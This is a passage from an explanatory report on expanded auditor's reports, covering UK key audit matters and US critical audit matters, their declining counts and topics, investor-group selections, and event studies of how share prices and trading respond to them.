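A second review, the FRC's *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), covered 278 reports, nearly 80 per cent of those on the largest listed companies, and found a further move away from generic wording. The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) signed 269 of the 278 reports, and three of them signed more than a quarter each. A change to one of these firms' templates would noticeably change the results for the whole market. The improvement may therefore owe more to a few decisions at head offices than to hundreds of separate decisions by audit teams.

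The reviewers were disappointed that most auditors did not explain why the risks they named changed from one year to the next. If an auditor names a pension valuation as a main risk one year and leaves it out the next, investors can't tell whether the risk went away or a worse one displaced it.

Few auditors published their findings. A small number did so in the first year, and investors liked it, so the FRC expected many more to follow. The number rose, but by less than the FRC had hoped. Audit firms told the FRC that the main reason was a lack of demand from the companies they audited. Investors wanted findings, but the company deals with the auditor and pays the fee.

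Despite the early progress, the FRC was again complaining about boilerplate by 2026. Some of the standard text comes from the rules. In the accounts of NCC Group, a UK cybersecurity company, the auditor's section on key audit matters opens with about 130 words that define the term, disclaim any separate opinion and warn that the list of risks is incomplete. Almost any listed company's auditor could use the same passage. Researchers who compare reports by length or shared wording have to remove it first, because two auditors might copy it word for word and then write completely different descriptions of their clients.

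### How UK auditors explained materiality

In the second-year reports, the FRC found little explanation of why auditors had chosen their materiality benchmark, or why the threshold had changed a lot since the previous year.

These reasons can matter more than the threshold itself. The fictional food group from the previous section had a pre-tax profit of £200 million and a materiality threshold of £10 million, or 5 per cent of profit. If its profit fell to £40 million the next year, the same method would give a threshold of £2 million. The auditor might instead switch to 0.5 per cent of the group's £2 billion of sales and keep the threshold at £10 million. This could be reasonable, because one bad year does not make the business smaller. But an error just under the threshold would now equal nearly a quarter of the year's profit. An investor who saw only "£10 million" in both reports would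 not know that the auditor had changed the method.

Auditors gave even less information about performance materiality, the lower figure they use to plan their tests. Only one firm routinely disclosed and explained it. If the overall threshold is £10 million, an auditor who sets performance materiality at £5 million instead of £7 million probably expects more errors, perhaps because the company's controls are weak. Many investors told the FRC they strongly wanted fuller disclosure on materiality, including how it affects the way auditors conduct the audit. Many audit firms replied that performance materiality was too technical to explain easily and doubted that more disclosure would be very useful. The FRC now requires these disclosures.

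### How many matters US auditors report

In the first months of the new rules, US auditors averaged about 1.8 CAMs per report at large accelerated filers, according to an analysis covered by Whitehouse (2019). The average has since fallen. The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) gives a count of 16,429 CAMs in 11,599 audit reports.

| Companies | Financial years ending | Average CAMs per report |
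|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 30 June 2019 to 29 June 2020 | 1.69 |
| Large accelerated filers | 30 June 2020 to 29 June 2021 | 1.61 |
| Large accelerated filers | 30 June 2021 to 31 May 2022 | 1.43 |
| Other companies | 15 December 2020 to 14 December 2021 | 1.23 |
| Other companies | 15 December 2021 to 31 May 2022 | 1.12 |

The last period for each group is incomplete, but it includes the December year-ends that most US companies use. Over roughly the same years, the share of reports with a single CAM rose from 49 to 65 per cent, according to Accounting Today's *Companies report fewer critical audit matters since PCAOB began requiring them*.

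The data firm Ideagen found an average of 1.51 CAMs per opinion in 2020 and 1.34 in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *CAMs disclosures decrease since 2020*. Ideagen's *Critical audit matters*, a review of more than 47,000 CAMs, put the average for fiscal 2024 at 1.27, with 77 per cent of opinions containing only one. Smaller companies, which tend to have fewer CAMs, were added to the count at the end of 2020, but that cannot explain the whole decline because the PCAOB found a fall within each group. In October 2026, Hood's *Is one CAM per audit report enough?* reported a new analysis in which the average was still falling towards one.

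These averages seem to leave out reports with no CAMs. Only 68 per cent of opinions in fiscal 2024 contained a CAM, according to Ideagen's *The mystery of the missing going concern critical audit matters*, so the 77 per cent with exactly one must be a share of those. If the other opinions counted as zero, the average would be about 0.9. Many of the opinions without a CAM probably cover companies that the rules exempt or that have very little to audit. In 2022, for example, auditors reported CAMs in only 3 per cent of opinions on SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy another business.

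The share of opinions with at least one CAM grew from 62 per cent in 2020 to 68 per cent in 2024. Fewer of these opinions now contain a second or third CAM, and one has become the usual number.

Auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States report more CAMs than auditors of US companies. Ideagen found an average of 1.67 for foreign filers in 2022 and 1.29 for US filers. The PCAOB also found that non-US auditors report more CAMs than US auditors, and suggested that they may have had more practice, since many were already choosing KAMs under international standards. The foreign companies may also be larger or more complicated than the average US company, which would give their auditors more to report. A fair test would compare companies of similar size in the same industry.

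### Which topics come up

The PCAOB's first report on CAMs, in December 2019, listed goodwill, other intangible assets and revenue among the most common topics. Revenue's share of all CAMs has since grown, from 12 per cent in 2020 to 17 per cent in fiscal 2024, according to Ideagen. Credit losses rose to second place after a new accounting standard required lenders to forecast losses over the life of a loan, which involves more guesswork than waiting for borrowers to fall behind.

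Topics are even more predictable within an industry. Ideagen puts the share of credit losses at 81 per cent in finance and that of revenue at 41 per cent in technology. Someone who knows that a company is a bank can usually guess the topic of its CAM, so anything new the auditor tells investors has to be in the description.

### A routine paragraph and three better ones

A routine CAM about revenue might read like this.

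> **Illustration of a routine CAM (fictional software company)**
>
> *Revenue recognition (Note 2)*
>
> The company's contracts may include several products and services. Management uses significant judgment to identify the separate obligations in each contract and determine when to recognize revenue. We identified revenue recognition as a critical audit matter because evaluating these judgments required a high degree of auditor judgment. We tested controls over revenue, read a sample of contracts, evaluated management's conclusions and tested the accuracy of its calculations.

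This covers everything AS 3101 requires, but it would fit most software companies unaltered. Investors can't learn from it how much revenue was in doubt, which kind of contract caused the trouble or whether the auditor made management change anything.

The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, which gives the board investors' views, has been trying to encourage better reporting. Each year it invites the public to nominate the CAMs and KAMs most useful for investment decisions, and its members vote on the nominations. They chose three for 2024 annual reports (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Investor Panel Selects Best Critical, Key Audit Matters of 2024*).

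Deloitte's CAM for Boeing concerned cost estimates for fixed-price development contracts, in which a manufacturer agrees to a price before it has finished designing the product. The manufacturer bears any costs above that price and must record the loss as soon as it expects one. Suppose a company has spent $3 billion on a $5 billion contract and expects to spend another $2.5 billion. It must record a loss of $500 million. If the remaining work costs 10% more than expected, the loss grows by half, to $750 million. Small changes in management's forecast can have a large effect on profit, so investors have good reason to care how the auditor checked it.

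An anonymous financial analyst at a large asset manager nominated the Boeing paragraph. The analyst praised Deloitte for being specific about the problem and the procedures, and said this gave investors a more nuanced understanding of a material issue. Deloitte had written two other CAMs about Boeing in similar detail, and the analyst thought this increased its credibility.

PwC's KAM for Rolls-Royce concerned long-term contracts, under which the engine maker has to estimate revenue and costs years ahead. Elizabeth Mooney, a former partner at the investment firm Capital Group, nominated it because PwC was fairly specific about which of management's estimates it challenged. She said this helped investors model earnings and cash flow and test different scenarios.

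She also liked its last sentence, in which PwC agreed that management's estimates were "materially appropriate, in the context of the financial statements taken as a whole". US auditors rarely give findings, but this one is not very informative, because PwC had already signed a clean opinion on the accounts and could hardly have done so if it thought these estimates materially wrong. Mooney suggested it would have been more helpful to say whether management's estimates were at the low or high end of the range the auditor considered acceptable.

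KPMG's key audit matter (KAM) concerned the money that Compass, a contract caterer, had set aside for taxes it might owe. Jared Goodman, a portfolio manager at Colorado's public employees' pension fund, nominated it. He praised KPMG for using numbers, setting out the steps of the audit and explaining why they were difficult. Investors are rarely tax experts, and the amounts depend on how tax authorities will treat disputed claims. KPMG also reported four KAMs, while many auditors report one or two. Goodman still wanted KPMG to give more of its opinion, including how confident it was and what had worried it.

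In the paragraphs the investors liked, unlike the software company's routine one, the auditors identified which estimates were hard and described their work in enough detail to follow. Rolls-Royce's auditor also gave a conclusion. But even these auditors mostly did not tell investors how close a judgment had been.

The vote shows what a few interested investors value, but it is not much evidence about the typical report. The group received 20 nominations for 2024, covering 11 companies, all audited by Big Four firms. The PCAOB Investor Advisory Group's *Investor Advisory Group Most Decision-Useful Critical or Key Audit Matters for 2023* (2024) explains that seven people or organisations made 26 nominations in the first round, for 2023. One of them, the analyst Jack Ciesielski, nominated all three winners: Deloitte's CAMs on goodwill and on insurance losses at the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway,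 and EY's on written-down stocks of raw materials at the vaccine maker Moderna.

Ciesielski's reasons suggest that a CAM can be useful even if it tells investors nothing new. He already considered goodwill and insurance reserves "touchy" at Berkshire, and was glad to see that the auditors agreed. Many investors also knew that Berkshire had had trouble with an earlier acquisition, the parts maker Precision Castparts. For an investor who already suspects a problem, the auditor's choice of topic confirms the suspicion, and the description of the work gives some idea of how closely the auditor looked into it.

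All three winners for 2023 were US CAMs, although KAMs made up 15 of the 26 nominations. This result also fits poorly with the view, which Goodman expressed at the group's 2025 meeting, that the UK leads the world in the quality of auditor reports. UK auditors took two of the three places for 2024. There were too few nominations for either result to show much about which country's reports are better on average.

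### What the investor group wants changed

In its January 2026 report on the 2024 selection, the PCAOB advisory group criticised auditors for rarely saying what they found, choosing routine topics and reporting too few CAMs, according to *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026). Members also suggested including more figures, describing more of the procedures and using more bullet points.

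The group wants the PCAOB to make auditors describe their conclusions, which they can currently leave out (Lynn, 2026, *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs*). This seems the most useful of its requests, since the conclusion is the one part of a CAM that an investor could not work out from the company's own notes. But PwC's sentence about Rolls-Royce shows that such a rule might achieve little. An auditor could comply by adding "we found management's estimates reasonable" to every CAM. The rule would need to require something more definite, such as where management's figure fell in the auditor's range.

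The group objects that many auditors repeat the same routine topics every year. It suggested that they might be afraid an unusual CAM would reveal something management wanted to keep private. But a repeated topic may simply reflect a continuing problem, such as a bank's need to estimate its credit losses every year. The group's own first choice for 2023 was about goodwill, one of the most common topics. Repetition does the most harm when the auditor also repeats the description, because investors then learn nothing about what changed during the year.

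Whether auditors should be asked for more CAMs is harder to judge. They could easily reach a higher number by adding routine paragraphs like the software company's, which would make reports longer but no more useful. More CAMs would help if they covered matters that auditors found difficult but left out.

Ho reported in *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Seeks Nominations for Best Critical, Key Audit Matters* that the group had invited a third round of nominations, for 2025 annual reports, due by 30 June 2026.

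### Why the numbers have fallen

The most charitable explanation for the fall in the number of CAMs is that auditors have become better at choosing which matters to report. Ideagen describes the trend as a simplification that signals "more focused communication". Revenue has taken a growing share of CAMs, though, and one might expect the remaining CAMs to become more distinctive if auditors were dropping their weakest material. The explanation could still hold, since an auditor who keeps only the most important matter may sensibly keep revenue. Testing it would require comparing the descriptions for the same companies over several years to see whether they became more specific as the number of CAMs fell.

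It also seems unlikely that audits simply became easier. In December 2022 the PCAOB warned auditors that the pandemic, inflation and geopolitical instability might make more areas difficult to audit and so produce additional CAMs, yet the average number of CAMs kept falling. Dennis McGowan of the Center for Audit Quality told Accounting Today that such trends are hard to interpret because each audit is unique, even from year to year at the same company. That is a good reason not to read much into a change at one company, but it is less persuasive for a fall across thousands of companies, where individual differences should largely cancel out.

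Experience may have played a part. In the first year, audit teams could not know how inspectors or courts would treat a missing CAM, so they might have included borderline matters and dropped them once nothing bad happened. But the PCAOB's suggestion about non-US auditors implies that auditors with more practice report more CAMs. Both may be true if auditors abroad learned under a system where reporting several matters is normal, while US auditors learned that one is enough.

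Fear of lawsuits could help explain why US numbers are low, but it explains the decline less well, because AS 3101 and the auditor's exposure to lawsuits did not change in any obvious way between 2019 and 2024. Pressure from companies has the same problem as an explanation, since companies presumably disliked awkward disclosures in the first year too. The UK firms' explanation for publishing so few findings is at least some evidence that companies' wishes influence what auditors write, but the counts can't show whether US companies persuade auditors to drop whole matters.

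Members of the investor group have argued most strongly that the definition of a CAM explains why auditors are reporting fewer of them. Martin Bauman, a former chief auditor of the PCAOB, told the group in 2023 that auditors had read "especially challenging" too narrowly and were reporting fewer CAMs than the board had intended. He proposed replacing "especially" with "more". Members of the group had already asked the PCAOB to delete the word because they worried that auditors were using it to avoid reporting matters. A fixed definition can't by itself make the number fall, but it can allow a decline if firms gradually interpret it more strictly.

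Doubt about a company's survival shows how much the definition excludes. Few things matter more to a shareholder, yet Ideagen found that only 6.5 per cent of the 8,044 opinions with a going-concern paragraph from 2020 to 2024 had a related CAM. Exemptions explain part of this, since most of these opinions contained no CAMs at all. But in fiscal 2024, 37 per cent of going-concern opinions had at least one CAM, and only about a fifth of those, or 7.7 per cent of all going-concern opinions, had one about going concern.

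Auditors may have good reasons not to write a CAM about going concern. Ideagen suggests that they may see it as duplicating the going-concern paragraph, or may have already written a CAM about the underlying problem, such as the company's debt. A company's lack of cash to last the year may also be easy to see, and an easy judgment isn't a CAM however bad the news is. Investors still get the warning in the going-concern paragraph, but the auditor may have no equivalent paragraph for other serious but straightforward problems.

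The best fit to the numbers among these explanations is that US auditors have settled on one CAM as the accepted number. AS 3101 says that most audits should have at least one, and members of the investor group worried that this wording signals to auditors that one or two are enough. That would explain why the share of opinions with any CAM rose while the number in each fell. This is an inference from counts, which do not show which matters auditors considered but left out.

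### What PCAOB inspectors found

Inspectors can read the working papers, so they can see what auditors considered. In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a bulletin aimed mainly at auditors of smaller public companies, staff wrote that they continued to find many deficiencies in how auditors chose, described and documented CAMs.

Some auditors had done nothing to determine whether there were any CAMs. Others had not considered every audit committee matter that related to material accounts, or had ignored some of the factors that AS 3101 lists. These auditors might have found no CAMs even with a proper search, but an investor who reads that the auditor identified none would reasonably assume that the auditor had looked for them.

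Other auditors failed to explain why a matter was a CAM or described their work on it inaccurately. The inaccurate descriptions are more troubling because investors can recognise a vague paragraph and ignore it, but they cannot know that an auditor did not carry out a procedure as described. A specific false description would probably mislead them more than a generic one. Anyone rating auditors' reports on wording alone would also miss the inaccuracy, and might give the report a high score.

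The PCAOB's bulletin does not give the number of audits it inspected or the number with these problems, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from auditors not following the rules. It reports that some of the better firms use forms that list every audit committee matter alongside the factors in the standard, and ask people outside the audit team to check draft CAMs for accuracy and boilerplate.

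The PCAOB has been studying the falling numbers since November 2023, when it added CAMs to its research agenda. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, reported that in June 2026 the board asked for public comment on research into why the average keeps declining and whether the definition misses areas that are hard to audit. The replies were divided. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, by November 2026 the staff planned to review again how CAMs have worked before deciding whether to pursue more research, new guidance or a change to the standard.

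## Share price and trading studies

Even a detailed account of a hard judgment may contain nothing new to investors. Researchers can test this by watching a company's shares when the auditor's report comes out, since investors who learn something important are likely to trade on it. Most who have done so found no clear reaction at large listed companies. A few found more trading or better loan terms, though some of those results are weaker than they first appear.

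### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's movement around an announcement with its normal behaviour. Researchers choose a short window, often the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after, so that other news has little time to interfere. They then estimate from ordinary days how the share tends to move with the market. The abnormal return on any day is:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

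Here R is the share's return and M is the market's return. β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's average return when the market does not move.

Suppose the fictional food group publishes its annual report on a Wednesday, and its shares have a β of 0.8 and an α of zero.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
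| Tuesday | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | −0.2% |
| Wednesday | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Thursday | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.1% | 0.3% |

The shares rose by 2 per cent in total, but market movements account for 0.8 percentage points of that. The remaining 1.2 per cent is the cumulative abnormal return, or £30 million if the group is worth £2.5 billion.

The average abnormal return across many companies can miss a reaction because rises and falls cancel out. If the auditor's report pushes half the shares up by 1 per cent and the other half down by 1 per cent, the average is zero. Researchers therefore also use the absolute size of the return, which ignores direction and would average 1 per cent in this example. Share prices move a little even without news, so the absolute figure is informative only when compared with its level on ordinary days.

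Trading volume can show a reaction to a key audit matter even when the share price does not change, because some investors may sell after reading it while others buy. Researchers usually divide the volume in the event window by the company's normal volume, so a ratio of 2 means twice as much trading as usual.

To tell whether expanded reports caused a change, researchers also need a comparison group whose auditors were still writing the old kind. If the average absolute return around the annual report rises from 2.0 to 2.3 per cent at companies with expanded reports, and from 3.0 to 3.2 per cent at the others, the estimated effect is the first rise minus the second, or 0.1 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without expanded reports.

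The hardest part of these studies is separating the effect of the auditor's report from the effect of everything else released with it. UK companies usually announce their earnings before they publish the annual report, which contains the auditor's report. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2015), in *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?*, found an average gap of about four weeks. They read 40 of the earnings releases, which averaged 42 pages and already contained the financial statements and condensed notes. The auditor's and audit committee's reports were the main new items in the annual report.

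The UK is a fairly good place to study price reactions to expanded audit reports, but in 2013 its audit committees also had to start describing the significant accounting issues they had considered. A price reaction to the annual report could therefore be a response to the auditor's report or to the audit committee's. In the United States, earnings figures often make it hard to isolate the audit report's effect. Myers and colleagues (2018) found that much of the apparent price reaction to auditors' going-concern doubts came from earnings news released at the same time.

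### What a missing reaction can mean

Miguel Minutti-Meza, an accounting professor who co-wrote several of these studies, reviewed the research in *The art of conversation* (2020). He argues that an expanded report will affect a company's value only if it contains new information or prompts the company to publish some. That information must also matter for investment decisions and point to a risk that the audit may not have dealt with. Many KAMs probably don't point to such a risk. If the auditor describes a difficult goodwill valuation and then signs a clean opinion, an investor who trusts the auditor has no obvious reason to sell.

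Investors can also use a report without trading. An index fund cannot sell a company's shares because of a KAM, but its managers can ask the directors about the discount rate or vote against keeping the auditor. A report that only confirms an investor's suspicions, as the Berkshire Hathaway CAMs did for Jack Ciesielski, may be useful without moving the share price.

Minutti-Meza adds that the usual tests measure an average effect, so they can't rule out that some investors learned something from some reports. The annual report also barely moves the price of many heavily traded shares, and a muted response might mean investors didn't read it. A burst of trading is weak evidence of usefulness by itself, because investors who misunderstand a KAM may trade on it too.

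The lack of a market reaction is decent evidence that the average report contained no big surprise, but much weaker evidence that nobody benefited from the report.

### The UK reform of 2013

*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared UK companies that needed expanded reports with companies that did not. From September 2013, the rules required expanded reports for companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange, but not for those on its Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which is meant for smaller and growing businesses. The study covered the two years before the change and the two years after it. It left out banks and other financial companies, which already face heavy disclosure rules.

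*Research Insights—Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, a summary of an early draft on the website of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), gives the average length of the expanded reports as 2,400 words, up from 757. Auditors named about four risks each. Typically, one of these did not appear in the audit committee's own report, so the auditor's report could contain at least some new information.

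Investors did not visibly respond to the expanded audit report. Neither absolute abnormal returns nor trading volume around the annual report changed detectably more at premium companies than at AIM companies. The reaction did not depend on the length of the audit report, the number of risks in it, the number of those risks missing from the audit committee's report, or the materiality threshold. Gutierrez and colleagues also found no change at the premium companies whose shares had moved most on their earnings, to which investors were presumably paying more attention.

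Absolute returns were significantly lower for long reports in one stricter test, which counted only the longest quarter of reports as long instead of the longest half. Trading volume showed no matching pattern, and the researchers gave the result little weight. With so many combinations of measures and cut-offs, one or two will probably look significant by chance.

The main weakness is the comparison group, because AIM companies are smaller and riskier than premium companies and there were too few similar pairs to match them properly. The two groups did seem to move in parallel before the reform, which makes the comparison more credible. Auditors are also least likely to surprise anyone about premium companies, because analysts follow most of them closely.

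The same study looked for effects on the cost and quality of audits. In the early draft, the estimated change in fees ranged from nothing to an increase of almost 4 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The published version found no evidence of a change. Companies with long reports did pay higher fees than similar companies with short ones, but probably because their audits were harder to begin with, not because they published more.

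The researchers used discretionary accruals to measure audit quality. An accrual is a gap between profit and cash. For example, if a company makes a £10 million sale in December and receives the money in January, the sale counts towards the first year's profit but brings in no cash that year. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its sales growth, equipment and profitability. The remainder is discretionary, and a large remainder may mean that managers stretched their estimates.

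Unexplained accruals did not fall at premium-listed companies relative to AIM companies. The researchers acknowledge that this measure of audit quality is indirect, but the more obvious signs of a good or bad audit were too rare to use. For example, only 21 of the 1,212 annual observations in their fee tests had a going-concern opinion. Reid and others later concluded that audit quality had improved. Gutierrez and colleagues found that the accruals part of that result depended on the method of calculating accruals and the years included.

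### Late, irrelevant or already known

Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, tried to explain the lack of a reaction in the UK. They found no relation between the number of risks of material misstatement (RMMs) in each report and either signed or absolute returns in the three days around publication.

A finding of no effect is convincing only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The researchers calculated that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a price reaction of 0.187 per cent for each additional RMM, or £9.35 million for a company worth £5 billion. For absolute returns, the figure was 0.136 per cent, or £6.8 million. They considered these amounts too small to matter economically.

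That seems right for a single risk but less clear for a whole report. With four RMMs, effects just below the detectable size could add up to almost 0.75 per cent, or about £37 million for the same company. The calculation also assumes a one-tailed test, in which researchers look for an effect in only one direction, making small effects easier to detect. A large average reaction to RMMs still looks very unlikely.

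Annual reports are long, so investors might take weeks to absorb what the auditor wrote. The researchers therefore measured each company's share return over the one, three, six and twelve months after publication, minus the return on a broad UK share index. They found no evidence of a delayed reaction to RMMs. Longer periods include more unrelated news, so this test is better at ruling out a large delayed reaction than a small one.

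**Irrelevance.** The researchers tested whether the risks auditors named had any bearing on what a company is worth, using a model that relates share price to earnings and net assets per share. If RMMs reflect real uncertainty in the accounts, investors might pay less for each pound of reported profit at a company with many of them. The researchers concluded from these tests that the risks were relevant. Companies with more RMMs also tended to have lower future cash flow, though not lower returns on their assets.

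The evidence on relevance may not be very robust. Minutti-Meza reports that, in a 2019 draft of the same study, RMMs reflected uncertainty about the accounts but did not change the relationship between a company's earnings and its value.

The researchers searched companies' earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls by hand, and found that the companies had already disclosed the great majority of the risks in the auditors' reports. For example, PwC named goodwill as an area of focus at the broker ICAP in 2014 because the goodwill's value depended on judgments about future results and the discount rate. ICAP had warned in its accounts the year before that goodwill might become impaired if management's estimates proved wrong.

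KPMG similarly reported on two legal claims involving the wealth manager Rathbone Brothers in April 2014. The company had described the litigation in its February earnings announcement and first reported it in its 2012 accounts. These earlier disclosures were probably not a response to the reform, because the FRC issued its standard less than four months before the first reports had to comply.

If a risk is relevant and the share price does not move when the auditor names it, investors had presumably taken it into account already. The search of earlier disclosures supports this directly, which makes prior knowledge a better explanation than delay or irrelevance. But investors should have reacted to the risks that the researchers could not find in those disclosures, and the study detected no reaction, although it could have detected one of about 0.3 per cent per new risk. Investors may have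 known about these risks from analysts or from similar companies, which the search did not cover.

At their editor's suggestion, Lennox and colleagues also estimated how many RMMs each company would be expected to have and tested whether the difference between the actual and expected numbers helped to explain the year's change in share price. It didn't, but neither did surprises in earnings, which normally move share prices. The test was therefore unlikely to detect any effect from an additional RMM.

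Investors can know about a problem without knowing how worried the auditor is. ICAP's accounts disclosed that goodwill depended on judgment. PwC's paragraph added that the auditor had focused on it, which shareholders could probably have guessed from the size of the balance. The evidence therefore covers only the kind of report auditors actually wrote, and investors might well react to one that revealed how close a judgment had been.

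### A draft that found more trading

Reid and her co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about investors. They compared trading in the shares of 293 premium companies around the last old-style report and the first expanded one. Volume relative to normal rose by 13.5 per cent over the two days starting with publication. Almost all the evidence came from companies with relatively few analysts, where an auditor's information should be most useful.

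Reid and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new reports explained the rise in trading volume. Volume did not rise around the earnings announcements, which came out before the reports. The rise around the reports was larger at the UK companies than at companies listed in New York, and larger than in the previous year. Analysts at Citigroup had judged KPMG's discussion of risk the most useful among the Big Four and EY's the least detailed, and trading increased more at KPMG's clients and less at EY's.

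The comparison between audit firms is the most interesting of these results, because differences between firms are what we would expect if investors were reading the text. But the evidence is weak. The difference for KPMG was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and clients of different firms may differ in other ways. The researchers also could not fully separate the effects of the auditor's report from those of the new audit committee report. Trading volume rose at companies whose committees already published more before the rules changed, but that result was also significant only at the 10 per cent level.

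Several differences might explain why Gutierrez and her co-authors found no effect in the same market. One is how the studies dated the annual reports. Gutierrez's team found that the Bloomberg date was often that of the earnings announcement instead. Reid's team had used Bloomberg dates, so their window might have caught earnings news. But all the companies in Reid's sample had announced earnings before the recorded date of the annual report, and the results held when Reid's team replaced or removed 47 dates for which another database had an earlier one.

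The measure may matter more, because trading volume is very uneven and a few companies with extraordinary trading can raise the average. In Reid's sample the average ratio rose from 1.44 to 2.06, or 43 per cent, but the increase was only 13.5 per cent after the researchers took logarithms to reduce the effect of extreme values. Logarithms should deal with most of the problem, but Gutierrez and colleagues also had a significant volume result that disappeared once they limited the influence of extreme values.

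The years studied and the comparison group seem the most likely explanation. Reid's main test covers one year on each side of the reform, and 2013 was an unusual year. Share prices rose and trading volume fell across the UK market. AIM companies experienced the same market, so they should help to separate the effect of the reform from that of the year. But only 42 companies from each market remained after Reid's team matched them by size and other traits. The difference between the two groups was in the expected direction, with a p-value of 0.08, which is suggestive at best. Gutierrez's team had two years on each side and discarded fewer companies, but its companies were less closely matched.

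According to Minutti-Meza, the draft was never published and is no longer in circulation. He co-wrote the rival study and so has an interest in the dispute, but the draft's status is still a reason to give it less weight. He also warns that journals are less likely to publish studies without significant findings. In this case, however, the same accounting journal published both UK studies that found no reaction, while the one that found more trading was never published.

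Reid's doctoral dissertation of the same title reports that information asymmetry fell after the UK reform, with the largest fall at companies about which less information was available. Information asymmetry is the gap between what better-informed and worse-informed traders know. The dissertation covers the auditor's and audit committee's reports together, so their effects are again hard to separate.

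### Smaller companies in London

If expanded reports are useful mainly where information is scarce, their effects should be easiest to see on AIM. Few analysts follow AIM companies, many of their shareholders are private individuals, and their profits are low and uncertain. Their auditors had to start reporting KAMs in 2017, four years after the auditors of premium-listed companies. The first reports typically contained two or three KAMs and ran to about 2,500 words.

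Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues studied this second wave in *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (2025). In their 2020 draft, they found a marginal increase in trading volume around the annual report, but it was highly sensitive to how they measured the reaction. They found no change in the cost or quality of audits.

There is little evidence that AIM investors benefited from expanded audit reports, although the researchers had expected them to benefit most. This counts against the idea that the first UK studies found nothing only because they looked at large, well-known companies. The result is not conclusive, because shares in small companies trade rarely and their prices are volatile, which makes a modest reaction harder to detect. AIM investors may also be less likely to read an auditor's report.

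### Critical audit matters in the United States

Staff at the PCAOB, the US regulator, tested stock-market data from the first year of CAMs, when the requirement applied only to large accelerated filers. *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020) reports no evidence that investors, on average, responded to the information in CAMs. The staff thought the benefits might appear later, as more investors became aware of CAMs. Fewer than a third of the investors they surveyed had ever seen one in an audit report.

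Academic studies of the same companies mostly agree. Burke and colleagues (2020) found no detectable market reaction after the requirements took effect. Bochkay and others supported that finding in a comment letter to the PCAOB covering 2,142 companies and 3,575 CAMs. As in the first UK studies, these were large companies whose investors are hard to surprise.

In *Are Critical Audit Matters Informative?*, Klevak and colleagues (2020) used software to classify the text of CAMs and the procedures in them. They found that the characteristics of a company's CAMs were related to the return and volatility of its shares around the time of the annual report, how much analysts' forecasts differed, and what analysts recommended.

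Klevak's team probably got a different result from the PCAOB because it compared companies with different CAMs over a single year. A company with complicated revenue is likely to have more CAMs, more volatile shares and more disagreement among analysts, and the volatility and disagreement could have existed before the auditor's report. Minutti-Meza similarly argues that the design does not support strong claims about cause.

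The Covid-19 pandemic also makes it hard to detect any small effect of the first CAMs on share prices. Most of these CAMs appeared in February 2020, and prices began to fall sharply late that month as the virus spread. Subtracting the market's return removes the average fall, but not the large differences between industries such as airlines and software.

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. They might be expected to pay closer attention than most investors, because they profit from finding weaknesses in a company's accounts before others do. Ahmed's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The impact of critical audit matters on market behaviour*, used 3,698 annual observations to compare short selling in companies that had to report CAMs with short selling in companies that did not yet have to.

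Ahmed found no significant relationship between CAMs and short selling, whatever their number or type. There was some evidence that short sellers were interested in particular topics. This might be a real effect, because short sellers would care more about some accounts than others, but it could also be another chance result.

The thesis also examines Twitter users, a much less specialised audience. Ahmed collected 824,916 tweets about 1,870 US companies from the month before and the month after each annual report. Only 1,905 of them, or about 0.2 per cent, concerned the same topic as one of the company's CAMs. Twitter users may prefer to discuss other things, but there is little sign that CAMs prompted them to discuss the topics auditors chose.

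### France, Hong Kong and mainland China

France has the longest record, because its auditors have had to justify their assessments since 2003. *Costs and Benefits of Reporting Key Audit Matters in the Audit Report* (Bédard, Gonthier-Besacier and Schatt, 2014) found very limited effects. In a version published in 2019, Bédard and others found no link between the first justifications and investors' reactions, audit fees, accruals or the time companies took to publish.

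They also found no effect for justifications that appeared for the first time in later years. This check is useful because a new item is more likely to surprise investors than one the auditor repeats every year. However, the French rules were a forerunner of KAMs and did not require auditors to choose matters in the same way.

Researchers disagree more about China. Hong Kong introduced KAMs for financial years ending in December 2016, and mainland China did so for most companies a year later. In *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022) used this gap to compare the two markets. They concluded that the reports contained little information that was specific to the company or relevant to its value. In a 2019 draft, they also found that the market reaction did not depend on the KAMs' length, their topics, or how far they overlapped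 with estimates the company had disclosed the year before.

Goh and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found that mainland investors did react. They compared mainland companies with about 90 whose shares also trade in Hong Kong and whose auditors had therefore started reporting KAMs a year early. Minutti-Meza, who co-wrote the Liao study, suggests that such design choices may partly explain the disagreement.

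Both comparison groups have faults. Companies with shares in two markets tend to be large and are not typical of mainland companies, and a group of 90 is small enough for a few unusual companies to affect the result. Liao's groups were much larger, but Hong Kong and the mainland have different investors, and share prices in the two markets can diverge for reasons unrelated to auditing. KAMs are plausibly more informative where companies disclose less and investors trust them less. The disappointing results from AIM are a reason for some caution about this, although small British companies differ from Chinese ones in many other ways.

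### Measures of risk and the terms of loans

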